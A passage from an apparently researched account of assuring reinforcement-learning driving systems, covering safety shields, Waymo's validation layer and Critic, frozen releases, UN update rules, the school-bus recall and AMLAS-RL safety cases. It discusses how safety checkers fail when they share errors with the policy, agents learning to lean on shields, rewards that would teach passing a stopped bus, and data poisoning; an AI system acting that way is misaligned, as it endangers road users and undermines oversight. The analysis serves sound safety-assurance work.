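The motorway checker allows for errors of 0.1 metres in its own car's starting position and 0.1 m/s in its speed. These margins cover ordinary measurement noise, but not a pedestrian whom the perception system misses entirely. In Tempe, Uber's perception software would have given even a perfectly verified checker no indication that the woman would be in the car's lane.

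Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose to handle missed objects with redundant sensing, so that at least two independent subsystems can detect any object. They say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate perception to their target of one in a billion. This estimate depends on the subsystems failing independently. By the rule of three, 100,000 hours without a dangerous error limits one subsystem to about 3 errors per 100,000 hours. If two such subsystems fail independently, the chance of both failing in the same hour is about 0.00003 × 0.00003, or roughly one in a billion. But heavy rain affects cameras and lasers together, and if it causes one in a hundred of each subsystem's errors, the chance of both failing is hundreds of times higher.

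Unlike the proof, the evidence about perception depends partly on the policy. If the policy learns to overtake more often, the sensors have to detect more cyclists from behind and more oncoming traffic at long range. After such an update, engineers don't need to reassess the checker's code, but they should measure how often perception fails in the situations the new policy gets into.

### Learning with a shield in the way

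A shield so restrictive that it allows only one action leaves the agent nothing to learn. For example, if a shield required the RSS gap of 40.4 metres both ahead and behind, a 4.5-metre car would need a space of about 85 metres to merge at 20 m/s. In a lane that carries 1,500 cars an hour at that speed, the average distance from one car to the next is 48 metres. The shield would seldom let the agent merge in this traffic, so the agent would learn little about how other drivers respond.

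Shields have nevertheless tended to help learning in experiments. Krasowski and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, compared the three kinds on balancing a pendulum and holding a simulated quadrotor steady in gusts of limited strength, using five learning algorithms with ten runs of each. The unshielded agents kept violating the safety limits even after their performance levelled off, while the shielded agents never violated them. In the harder quadrotor task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than projection or masking, and required fewer interventions.

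The ranking may not carry over to driving. For continuous actions, the masking method could use only a box-shaped set of safe actions centred on the full range, which excludes many safe actions. The quadrotor also has no traffic around it. Of the 18 driving studies in the survey, only two included physical experiments, one of them with a small F1TENTH race car.

Developers also have to decide which action the agent should learn from. Suppose the policy proposes to accelerate, the shield brakes instead, and the step earns 0.5 points. The training record could take four forms:

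| What the agent learns from | Action in the record | Reward in the record |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal | Accelerate | 0.5 |
| The proposal, with a penalty | Accelerate | 0.5 minus the penalty |
| The executed action | Brake | 0.5 |
| Both | One record for each action | 0.5 minus the penalty for accelerating, 0.5 for braking |

Crediting only the proposed action teaches the agent that trying to accelerate is harmless, because the shield's braking produced the good result. Crediting the executed action accurately reflects what happened on the road but gives the agent no evidence about the dangerous proposal. Its critic can then overrate that proposal, just as an offline learner's critic overrates actions missing from the recordings. Crediting the executed action also suits off-policy methods better than on-policy ones, since the current policy did not choose to brake.

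In the quadrotor tests, penalizing the agent for proposing unsafe actions gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, with both replacement and projection. Agents trained this way also outperformed the unshielded agents on average. Learning from the executed action, or from both the proposed and executed actions, improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement.

### Taking the shield away

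A policy that is never penalised for driving too close can come to rely on its shield. This matters less if the shield always works and remains in the deployed car. But if a perception error stops the shield from detecting a hazard, a policy that depends on it provides no backup.

Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, trained agents with a shield and tested them without it. Each agent learned to follow one car on a simulated straight motorway, using the same basic method as Kendall and colleagues' car. The shield consisted of two "safety cages", rules that each set a minimum braking level from 0 to 1. One depends on headway, the time the car needs to cover the gap at its present speed. The other depends on the time until a collision if neither car changes speed. The car applies the highest of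 the three braking levels set by the agent and the two cages.

For a headway between 1 and 1.6 seconds, the minimum braking level is 1 − 0.5 × headway. A car travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 24 metres has a headway of 1.2 seconds, so it must brake at 0.4 or more. If the agent proposes 0.1, the car brakes at 0.4. At that speed the headway cage does not intervene until the gap is below 32 metres, whereas the RSS example required 40.4 metres. The cages are easy to read and test, but they come with no proof that they prevent every collision.

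Over 5,000 training episodes of up to five minutes each, the agent without cages had 30 collisions and the agent with cages had none. Kuutti and colleagues also trained a much smaller network, with settings that they deliberately left poor. They then switched the cages off and tested all four agents in 120 scenarios, about ten hours of driving:

| Network | Cages during training | Collisions in tests without cages | Shortest headway in tests |
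|---|---|---|---|
| Full | No | 0 | 1.53 s |
| Full | Yes | 0 | 1.69 s |
| Small | No | 120 | 0 s |
| Small | Yes | 0 | 0.79 s |

The agents trained with cages did not become dependent on them. The small network learned to drive only because the cages kept it out of danger early in training. In further tests, a lead car trained to provoke crashes got much closer to this agent but did not cause a crash.

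The test was fairly easy, though. The lead car normally braked hard only about once an hour, so ten hours contained about ten emergencies. By the rule of three, ten hours without a collision is compatible with a true rate of about one collision every three hours. The caged agents in these tests had also lost 0.1 points in training whenever they triggered a cage. Kuutti and colleagues trained a version without that penalty but did not report how it drove with the cages off, so the penalty may explain why the agents did not come to rely on the cages.

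Developers can check any shielded policy for the same problem by testing it in simulation with the shield on and off, and by counting how often the shield intervenes. Judging by the number of interventions, the stripped-down learner in Li and colleagues' 2026 comparison relied heavily on its filter.

### Advice is weaker than a veto

Some methods mix a rule-based driver's advice into the policy's actions, with no power to block them. Han and Yilmaz (2022), in *Learning to Drive Using Sparse Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, used a "sparse expert" that gives a driving command only at intervals, such as every 5 metres. In the CARLA simulator, their car carried out a weighted average:

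action = (σ_E² × policy's action + σ_P² × expert's action) / (σ_E² + σ_P²)

σ_E and σ_P measure the uncertainty of the expert and the policy, so whichever is more certain has more influence. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the expert wants a throttle of 0, with an uncertainty of 0.1, while the policy wants 0.8. If the policy's uncertainty is 0.3, the result is 0.08. After more training, the policy's uncertainty might fall to 0.05, and the result rises to 0.64. A policy that is confident and wrong can therefore overrule the expert. Even 0.08 might not be enough, because Han and Yilmaz give 0.005 as an example of the throttle value below which the car brakes.

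They say that the expert's guidance ensures safe exploration. Their figures for the first training episode support a weaker claim:

| Method | Share of route completed | Collisions | Collisions per full route at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse expert guidance | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| Residual learning | 4.9% | 1 | 20 |
| Imitation penalty | 2.4% | 1 | 41 |
| SAC, no guidance | 2.7% | 2 | 75 |

Han and Yilmaz's method had far fewer collisions per mile than the others, but it drove so much further that it had the most collisions in the episode. It had four, which would have ended the experiment if this first drive had been on a real street. One episode per method is very little evidence for comparing them.

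### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo uses a separate checker in its commercial driverless service. In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the trajectories its machine-learning model generates. Readers could easily have pictured a small program with fixed rules, like an RSS checker.

In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described the company's safety layer as independent but also "AI-based". The layer checks every proposed trajectory against hard physical limits and traffic laws, and Waymo says it uses techniques like reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI to do this. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

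A checker trained on many people at the kerb could judge better than fixed rules whether someone is about to cross or is waiting for a bus. Fixed rules can't tell the two apart, so they either stop the car for both or risk driving on when someone is about to cross. But the case for shields was that the safety claim could rest on something that is simpler than the policy and that engineers can specify and verify. If the checker is a large network, engineers have to show that it is reliable in the same way as the policy, using data, simulation and test miles, and repeat at least some of that work when they retrain it. If they trained it by reinforcement learning, they also have to scrutinise its reward as closely as the policy's.

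The strength of the original argument depends on what the learned parts of the safety layer are allowed to do. If they can only reject additional trajectories, conventional code can still enforce the physical limits, and a mistake by the network makes the car too cautious. If they predict where a pedestrian will be, or can approve a trajectory that a fixed rule would reject, their mistakes can let a dangerous trajectory through. It is unclear from Waymo's two descriptions which of these applies, and neither includes figures for how often the layer intervenes or fails to intervene when it should.

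The safety layer may also not be independent of the driving system it checks. According to Waymo's 2025 description, the same foundation model generates trajectories and produces signals for validating them. This sharing saves computation and may improve both tasks, but an error in the shared model could affect both the trajectory and the check on it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the driver proposes a dangerous trajectory once per 10,000 kilometres and the checker misses one in 1,000 of them. If the errors are independent, one dangerous trajectory gets through every 10 million kilometres. If 1 percent of the dangerous proposals come from a perception error that also misleads the checker, one gets through about every 900,000 kilometres, roughly eleven times as often. Perfecting the checker's rules would then reduce the rate by less than a tenth.

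## Freezing the trained policy and controlling updates

Developers can also freeze the policy itself rather than let it keep changing behind a fixed shield. They end training, fix the network's parameters, and then test and release exactly that network. Passengers ride with the policy that engineers tested, and assessors have the defined item that ISO 26262 requires.

Developers can continue training outside the vehicle. Suppose version 12 of a policy brakes late for cyclists at one kind of junction. Its developers find this in recordings from cars in service and train version 13 on a computer, while version 12 goes on driving unchanged. They test version 13 at such junctions and in the situations version 12 already handled. Then they install it, preferably in a few cars first. If it does badly, they can reinstall version 12, as long as the rest of the software still works with it.

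### Waymo's inner and outer loops

Waymo describes a cycle of this kind for its driverless service, but outsiders can check only parts of that description.

In December 2025, Waymo divided its training into two loops. In the inner loop, the driving model is trained in simulation by reinforcement learning, with rewards or penalties for its actions. A separate model, which Waymo calls the Critic, evaluates the driving and has a broader role than the critic network in Kendall and colleagues' car.

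The outer loop starts with recordings of driverless trips, which the Critic searches for poor driving. Waymo generates better alternatives for those moments to use as training data. It then tests the improvements in the simulator, where the Critic checks whether the problem is fixed. Waymo installs the new driver in its cars only after its safety review has found no unreasonable risk. Ren and colleagues built their training data in a similar way, but in their recordings a human had marked each mistake by taking over. Waymo's driverless trips have no human to take over, so the company depends on the Critic, riders and local people to notice mistakes.

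Waymo first trains models that are too large to run in a car, then trains smaller ones to imitate them and do the driving. Validation has to cover the smaller models, because a copy can lose a rarely needed skill while scoring about the same on average.

In August 2026, Waymo warned that without a good critic the driver risks "grading its own homework". But the Critic and the simulator derive from the same foundation model as the driver, so they could share its errors, as could the validation layer. For instance, if the driver ignored a crossing guard's hand signals, the Critic might not flag the error.

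### Who approves a release

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe Waymo's safety review from inside the company. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company carries out this review before safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas and changes of vehicle.

The review uses twelve acceptance criteria. Some concern the quality of the engineering work, including system safety, verification and validation. Others concern the driving itself, which Waymo evaluates with staged scenarios, such as tests of collision avoidance, and with simulated deployments. Four of the criteria deal with severe outcomes and with problems that Waymo discovers along the way:

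| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| High severity | How well testing covers foreseeable scenarios that could cause serious injury, how often new ones turn up, and how the system would probably perform in them |
| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs found on the road or in simulation, each rated by its worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour; any risk that stays above "very low" after mitigation needs its own approval and a deadline |
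| Field safety | New sources of harm in service, with the option of suspending all or part of the service |

Each method has an owner, who reports on the candidate release. A steering committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation based on the reports, and a Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to relax a target because a release has missed it. The people who write the safety case are independent of those who developed the review methods, but everyone involved works within the company.

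In Favaro and colleagues' account, approval can come with conditions. The board can exclude dense fog from the operational design domain, cap the fleet's mileage, give some cities more of that mileage than others, and introduce the release in stages. A mileage cap limits the expected harm even when the harm per mile is uncertain.

Staging has a cost, however. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. Suppose a new release has a fault that appears once per 100,000 miles:

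| Share of the fleet with the release | Miles in a week | Expected occurrences | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10% | 200,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 100% | 2,000,000 | 20 | nearly 100% |

Waymo would probably miss the fault during a cautious first week. It would find the fault only after exposing more people to it, and only if somebody recognised it.

Waymo draws the evidence for a release partly from the candidate itself and partly from earlier releases it considers still relevant. That judgement matters because miles driven by an earlier version count towards the new one only if the update did no damage. Waymo also compares each release with earlier ones on a set of quick indicators, which it calls "hillclimbing" metrics. Favaro and colleagues say these are not meant as a cost function for formal optimisation, which is reassuring because an indicator loses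 much of its value once an agent has trained on it.

Outsiders can't tell from the paper how safe a release has to be. The high-severity criterion has "X%" in place of a threshold, and the company combines the twelve results by judgement instead of a formula. Favaro and colleagues say that meeting the criteria is not sufficient to show the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo also has a commercial interest in how much evidence regulators demand. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the standards Waymo favours would reward its long head start in testing.

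### The UN debate on cars that keep learning

With online learning, a car would change its own parameters while in service. GRVA, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles, has discussed this several times.

The expert from CLEPA, the European association of car suppliers, distinguished learning by individual vehicles from learning by a fleet during a February 2021 discussion of Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021). If each car learns alone, a fleet of 3,000 soon contains 3,000 different policies. In fleet learning, all the cars contribute recordings and later receive the same new policy.

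Mileage gives much stronger evidence about a policy when the whole fleet uses it. A fleet about the size of Waymo's in late 2025 has 3,000 cars and drives two million miles a week. If all the cars share one frozen policy and a given fault doesn't occur for a week, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate at about one per 670,000 miles. If each car has its own policy, the same week gives only about 670 miles of evidence for each policy, and the limit is about one per 220 miles.

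By September 2022, the expert from the carmakers' organisation OICA had supported requiring approval before deployment for any new version of AI software that matters for a vehicle's type approval, according to the session report under UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The expert from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, said developers would need to freeze and test such software first.

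The associations CLEPA and OICA set out their view in *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), which GRVA discussed that May. The French expert welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it. Japan's expert raised concerns about what happens to the technology after deployment. The ITU expert praised the paper but advised GRVA to go further and consider a general ban on online learning in automotive products.

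OICA's rule and the ITU proposal would have similar effects on a car that learns by itself, because nobody could approve a new version every few minutes. But a car that proposed one update a month and waited for approval could satisfy OICA's rule, while a general ban might exclude it, depending on how the ban defined online learning.

GRVA's work led to its draft resolution, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which went to the World Forum that November. In January 2024, GRVA lowered the draft's status by replacing "resolution" in the title with "guidance document", and in March, Canada and the European Commission saw no need for the forum to endorse it yet. The forum adopted it in June 2024 as UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). It recommends that manufacturers validate AI systems before deployment and not use updates to change certified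 functions significantly without renewed certification. Neither recommendation amounts to the general ban that the ITU expert had suggested. A year later, delegates were still discussing whether to set up a separate group on AI.

### The binding rules on updates

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) entered into force in January 2021 and binds manufacturers in countries that apply it. It requires manufacturers to have a software update management system, a set of procedures for preparing, checking, documenting and delivering updates. An approval authority examines the procedures and certifies them for at most three years, according to a training presentation by Intecs Solutions (2021).

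The manufacturer then has to check whether each update affects the vehicle's existing approval. If it does, the manufacturer needs an extension or a new approval. The RXSWIN is an identification number for the software configuration that matters for approval, and the manufacturer must be able to show which software versions belong to it. According to the software company itemis, the rules cover updates installed by cable in a workshop as well as those sent over the air.

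These rules fit a frozen policy well. A company can retrain quickly as long as it knows what it has changed and whether the change matters. But like the British code for road tests, the rules assume that software comes in versions. If a car altered its own network every minute, its driving could change while its identification number stayed the same, and an authority could no longer use the number to identify what it had approved.

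It is less clear whether UN Regulation No. 185, the new regulation on automated driving, specifically covers learning in service. A manufacturer that wants its cars to learn on the road would at least have to defend that choice in the safety case the regulation requires. A more specific rule could still come, since the group responsible has asked to prepare further amendments. GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the latest date for the final drafts.

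The EU's AI Act of 2024 reaches cars mostly indirectly. It classes some AI safety components of vehicles as high-risk but exempts them from most of the duties that normally follow, because vehicles have their own approval law. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new rules under Regulation 2019/2144 on vehicle safety. The Commission adopted its type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles under that regulation, so a future revision of those rules could include the Act's requirements. One of these requirements concerns systems that keep learning after sale. It does not forbid such learning, but developers must limit feedback loops in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

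American law has no type approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. Waymo therefore largely decides for itself whether to freeze and review each release for its American fleet.

### A frozen fleet still learns from its mistakes

A frozen policy doesn't explore, so its cars never swerve just to learn what happens, and they drive as well as the policy can. But the outer loop uses the current version's errors to improve the next one, and those errors happen with passengers on board and pedestrians and other drivers nearby.

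The sum of expected harm over training also applies to service, with successive releases replacing successive stages of training. Released policies act without exploration noise, and each has passed a review. But each term in the sum is both the operational risk of one release and part of the expected harm of collecting data for the next.

Waymo could in principle avoid that drawback by learning only from simulation and test drives, but it wrote in its 2025 account that there is "simply no substitute" for fully autonomous driving, because simulation and supervised tests can't reproduce everything a car meets when it drives itself. It repeated the point in 2026. If Waymo is right, the public is part of the learning process even though the cars never explore.

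That doesn't make the risk unreasonable. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, and if that holds for each release, people near the cars are safer than they would be around human drivers. The figure is again Waymo's own, and it averages over many versions, so one bad release might not show up in it.

Freezing also provides limited evidence about each version. Kalra and Paddock calculated a requirement of 275 million miles without a death. At two million miles a week, a release would have to stay unchanged for more than two and a half years to cover that distance. The releases affected by Waymo's school-bus recall were in use for at most eleven weeks before the first corrected release.

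### The school-bus recall

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars that had slowed or stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In its filing for NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed this to its software release of 20 August. The software already had features to keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users, it sometimes classified the car as being in the way, and the car moved off.

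The filing doesn't mention reinforcement learning, so the recall is evidence about updates and not about that training method. An existing function became dangerous because engineers had changed a different one. If Waymo followed its own procedure, the release had passed the company's safety review.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the release with the fault |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
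| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph and passes the bus |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee approves a special update |
| 5–17 November | The update reaches all affected cars |
| 2 December | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 driving systems |

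The first corrected cars were on the road 44 days after the first known case. By the time of the recall filing, the whole fleet had had the update for three weeks. That is quick for the car industry, partly because Waymo owns all the cars. Still, at two million miles a week, the fleet covered roughly 15 million miles between mid-September and the start of the correction.

Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, all from between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. Schools in Austin documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta documented six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. By late January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen in Austin. The totals cover different periods, and a school camera can record a violation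 that never leads to a citation or that has another cause.

The update did not end the problem. The Austin school district complained of five violations after Waymo had assured it in a letter of 5 November that the updates were in place, as quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since the rollout took until 17 November, but cars also passed Austin school buses on 12 and 14 January, after the rollout was complete.

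In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy had worked. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency noted that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date. The violations therefore continued, but the update may still have reduced them. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months, while almost a year had passed since the update, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if they had become much rarer. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

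Some of the later cases may have other causes. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the 12 January case. The car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past with the stop arms still out. Investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

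A validated policy can therefore produce a dangerous result when a person gives it wrong information. Maps can have the same effect. The ITU expert warned GRVA in 2023 that map updates could make driving systems perform worse, and Waymo says it updates its maps continuously. Freezing the network's parameters does not stop these inputs from changing, so the company has to control and test them too.

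### Should a car learn in service?

The best argument for online learning is that roads change faster than developers release new software. A city can make a street one-way overnight, and a car with a policy suited to the old layout may make the same mistake every day until the next update. A car that learned from its first mistake might do better on the next trip. It could also adjust to worn tyres or to how people drive in a particular town.

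This works best for common events. A car in a fleet like Waymo's drives about 670 miles a week, so it would meet an event that happens once per 100,000 miles about once every three years. It could hardly learn to handle that event from its own driving. The whole fleet would meet it about 20 times a week.

Fast learning also needs fast and correct feedback. When a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus, it hit nobody and reached its destination sooner. An agent rewarded for progress and penalized for collisions would have learned to do it again. An agent that treated the remote assistant's answer on 12 January as correct would have learned not to wait for a bus with its stop arms out. A review before the next release at least gives people time to notice that the agent has learned the wrong behavior.

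Frequent small updates can also make a policy drift, meaning that its behaviour gradually changes in ways nobody chose. Suppose, for illustration, that each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spoiling a rarely used manoeuvre. A car that updates itself ten times a day would have a 63 percent chance of at least one such loss within 100 days. The loss could go unnoticed for months if the car didn't need the manoeuvre. Other people could also influence the training on purpose. A group that kept stepping in front of a learning car, for example, could teach it to avoid their street. OICA's expert called "poisoned data" a major issue in the 2023 discussion.

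If each car learned its own policy, recalls would be much harder. Waymo could identify the cars to recall for the school-bus fault by their software version, estimate that all of them had it, and send them the same correction. With 3,067 different policies, engineers would have to find out which cars had learned the fault and whether one correction worked for all of them. But when all cars share one version, a single bad release puts the same fault into the entire fleet.

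A frozen policy can still respond to changing conditions if developers give it the right information. Gigaflow's agents, for example, received values for their vehicle's steering and throttle response. A car could estimate its tyre grip while driving and pass the estimate to a fixed policy that engineers have tested over the whole range of grip. The car's behaviour would then change without any change to the policy's parameters. A fixed policy could also respond to a new one-way street by reading it from an updated map.

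Companies can also respond to a new hazard faster than they can retrain, by keeping the cars away from it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns Waymo cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps while it developed the final remedy, and all affected cars had these interim measures by 20 April 2026. NHTSA reported in a later recall notice that Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a software fix for cars that might enter closed freeway construction zones.

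Such restrictions make a company lose business, so whether to adopt them is a matter of judgement. In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when school buses were running. Waymo refused, according to a district spokesperson cited by CBS News.

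## Building a safety case for a component trained by reinforcement learning

Simulation, shields, frozen releases and service restrictions each remove some risk, but a developer still has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600 and the new UN rules both require a safety case for this. The learned policy needs its own part of that case, and researchers at the University of York in England have done much of the research on what that part should contain.

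### Arguing that a system changes safely

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, drew an outline argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to narrower claims, to evidence and to the context in which it holds. Their top-level claim is that the system is acceptably safe. To give it a definite meaning, developers have to state which system they mean, where it will operate and what the people affected would accept. Four narrower claims support it:

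| Claim | What it could mean for a lane-keeping car |
|---|---|
| Safe configuration | The current policy drives without unacceptable risk |
| Safe reconfiguration | A training update adds no new hazardous behaviour |
| Safe transition | If a safe update isn't possible, the car can reach its fail-safe state without causing a crash |
| Fail-safe state | The car is acceptably safe there, even if it can no longer do its job |

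The fail-safe state depends heavily on where the car is. Kendall and colleagues' car could simply stop, because it was doing 10 km/h on a private road. Stopping in the middle lane of a motorway would endanger the passengers, so the claim about the transition to a fail-safe state has to cover the whole manoeuvre to somewhere safer. Bragg and Habli give the example of a car that keeps control until it has slowed enough for a human to take over.

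Bragg and Habli think the safety methods engineers use for predictable systems are inadequate for reinforcement learning. With those methods, engineers predict during design how a system will behave, constrain it and argue that the constraints prevent harm. That argument no longer holds if the predictions stop being true, and a system that keeps learning may later make different decisions. Bragg and Habli also object that the traditional methods mostly concern hardware. That objection is weaker, since one of the three analysis techniques they list was designed for software.

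The objection about prediction applies in full only while the system is learning. Once developers freeze a policy, they need to show that the system has been reconfigured safely once per release rather than after every training update. But a frozen policy can still behave unexpectedly in situations engineers never tested, so freezing it doesn't make the traditional methods sufficient.

Bragg and Habli draw instead on Safety-II, an approach that concentrates on a system's ability to cope with conditions nobody predicted. They also consider letting the system update its own safety case as it learns, which they call highly contentious. Self-updating would be a risky way to assess a policy trained with a flawed reward, because the same flaw could end up in the safety case.

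They also warn that excessive constraints can make a system less safe. A rule against crossing the centre line protects oncoming traffic, but it also stops a car from swerving round a child when the other lane is empty. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* that participants in a 2024 seminar had a similar concern about safety monitors that restrict a system too much.

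Bragg and Habli think constraints might also interfere with learning, because an agent that can never do anything wrong may not find out what makes a situation dangerous. In the experiments with shields, however, the shields tended to help learning, though the tasks were fairly simple.

Bragg and Habli give no evidence for any of the four supporting claims, so developers can learn from their argument what they need to show but will get very little help with showing it.

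### From datasets to plans

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) gives more practical help. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, which run alongside development. Each stage produces evidence and provides an argument template for the developers to fill in.

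The method is designed mainly for supervised learning, and its example is a network that recognises stop signs. The network must detect a sign correctly in 95 percent of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, and place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The chance of a false stop sign must be below 1 percent per frame. At ten frames a second, a network that barely meets this limit could report a false stop sign about every ten seconds. The requirement is reasonable only because another component combines many frames before the car brakes. Troubitsyna and colleagues argue more generally that safety is a property of the whole system, and call a "safety metric for ML" a contradiction.

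In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) used AMLAS to write a complete safety case for a learned component in a pedestrian emergency-braking system that ran only in a simulator. The safety case has 34 supporting documents and datasets, and the project took about two years, according to a later thesis that built on it.

Imrie and colleagues adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning in 2025 and called the result AMLAS-RL:

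| Stage | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Describe the system, its surroundings and the component's safety requirements | The same |
| 2. Requirements | Translate these into measures such as detection accuracy | Set requirements for whole sequences of actions, and mark any that conflict with the task |
| 3. Data | Collect datasets for development, internal testing and verification | Write a training plan, an internal test plan and an independent verification plan |
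| 4. Learning | Train the model, test it and record the design choices | Also record the reward and any cost function |
| 5. Verification | Test on data kept back from development | Carry out the verification plan, with a focus on situations where the agent might fail |
| 6. Deployment | Test the model in the complete system and log its errors | Log the sequence of events that led to each error |

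The requirements change in stage 2 because it is hard to call a single action safe or unsafe. Steering two degrees to the left can start a good overtaking manoeuvre or a crash, depending on what the car does next. Imrie and colleagues therefore expect the requirements for a policy that controls the whole vehicle to be much the same as those for the vehicle itself.

In stage 3, developers can't collect a dataset in advance, because the agent's actions determine what it experiences. Instead, they write a training plan that covers the simulator, how episodes begin and end, how the agent observes its surroundings and what the team will record. The internal test plan describes how the developers will check the trained policy. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers don't see while building the system, so they can't tune the policy to pass.

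AMLAS lists relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness as criteria for data, and Imrie and colleagues apply the same criteria to a simulator. For instance, an accurate simulator reproduces how the real vehicle moves, and a complete one covers the conditions the vehicle will meet. These criteria are useful, but somebody still has to think of the right details to check, such as where the stop lines end in the Tartu simulator.

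Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) also found it hard to construct safety cases for components trained by reinforcement learning, so they developed another framework besides AMLAS-RL in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*. They demonstrated it on three applications in small drones.

### A delivery vehicle that passed on average

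Imrie and colleagues tried their method on a simulated delivery vehicle with two driven wheels. The vehicle has to reach a goal in a space with an obstacle and eight unsafe zones, all placed at random. Its energy runs out after 250 timesteps. Spending about 20 timesteps or more in the zones could damage the goods, and a collision with the obstacle ends the mission.

The requirements are a success rate of at least 60 percent, at most 20 timesteps in unsafe zones and a collision probability of at most 0.1. The last requirement is garbled in print and could be read as a 10 percent chance of *not* colliding, but the tests make clear that it limits the chance of a collision.

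The agent learned by deep deterministic policy gradients, the method Kendall and colleagues used. It earned reward for getting closer to the goal and lost some for entering a zone or hitting the obstacle. The development team then ran 1,000 random trials and passed the policy to the verification team, which ran 500 more random trials and another 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The verification team also used 5,000 trials to build a simplified probability model of the vehicle's journeys and checked the requirements with a program called PRISM.

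| Requirement | Internal tests | General verification | Probability model | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal: at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 60.4% | 57.6% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones: at most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 17.52 | 23.48 |
| Hits the obstacle: at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements in the general tests but failed two of them when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that it isn't ready for deployment and advise going back to stage 3 to revise the plans.

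Random trials seldom start so close to the obstacle, so the problem barely showed in the general average. If one in twenty did, those trials would raise the average time in unsafe zones by only about 0.4 timesteps. In service, though, a vehicle at a depot with a pillar beside the loading bay could start every mission that way. The verification team found the weakness because it chose a difficult situation and reported the result separately.

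As written, the requirement about unsafe zones limits every mission to 20 timesteps, but the tests compare only an average with that limit, so individual missions could have far exceeded it. Imrie and colleagues don't report the share of missions above 20 timesteps, which would be a better test.

The margins are also small. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59 percent would reach the goal in at least 600 of 1,000 trials about one time in four. The failure near the obstacle could equally be due to chance, since a vehicle with a true rate of exactly 60 percent would do that badly in 250 trials about a quarter of the time. The rise from 15.51 to 23.48 timesteps is large enough to be more convincing, but nobody can say how much more without knowing the spread of the results.

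For the success rate, the probability model is probably no stronger as evidence than another batch of trials. The vehicle uses one unit of energy per timestep, and the model's states include the energy left. If the model tracks each unit, its probability of reaching the goal is the share of the 5,000 trials that reached it. Such models can still help engineers see which paths lead to trouble, one of the uses Imrie and colleagues suggest.

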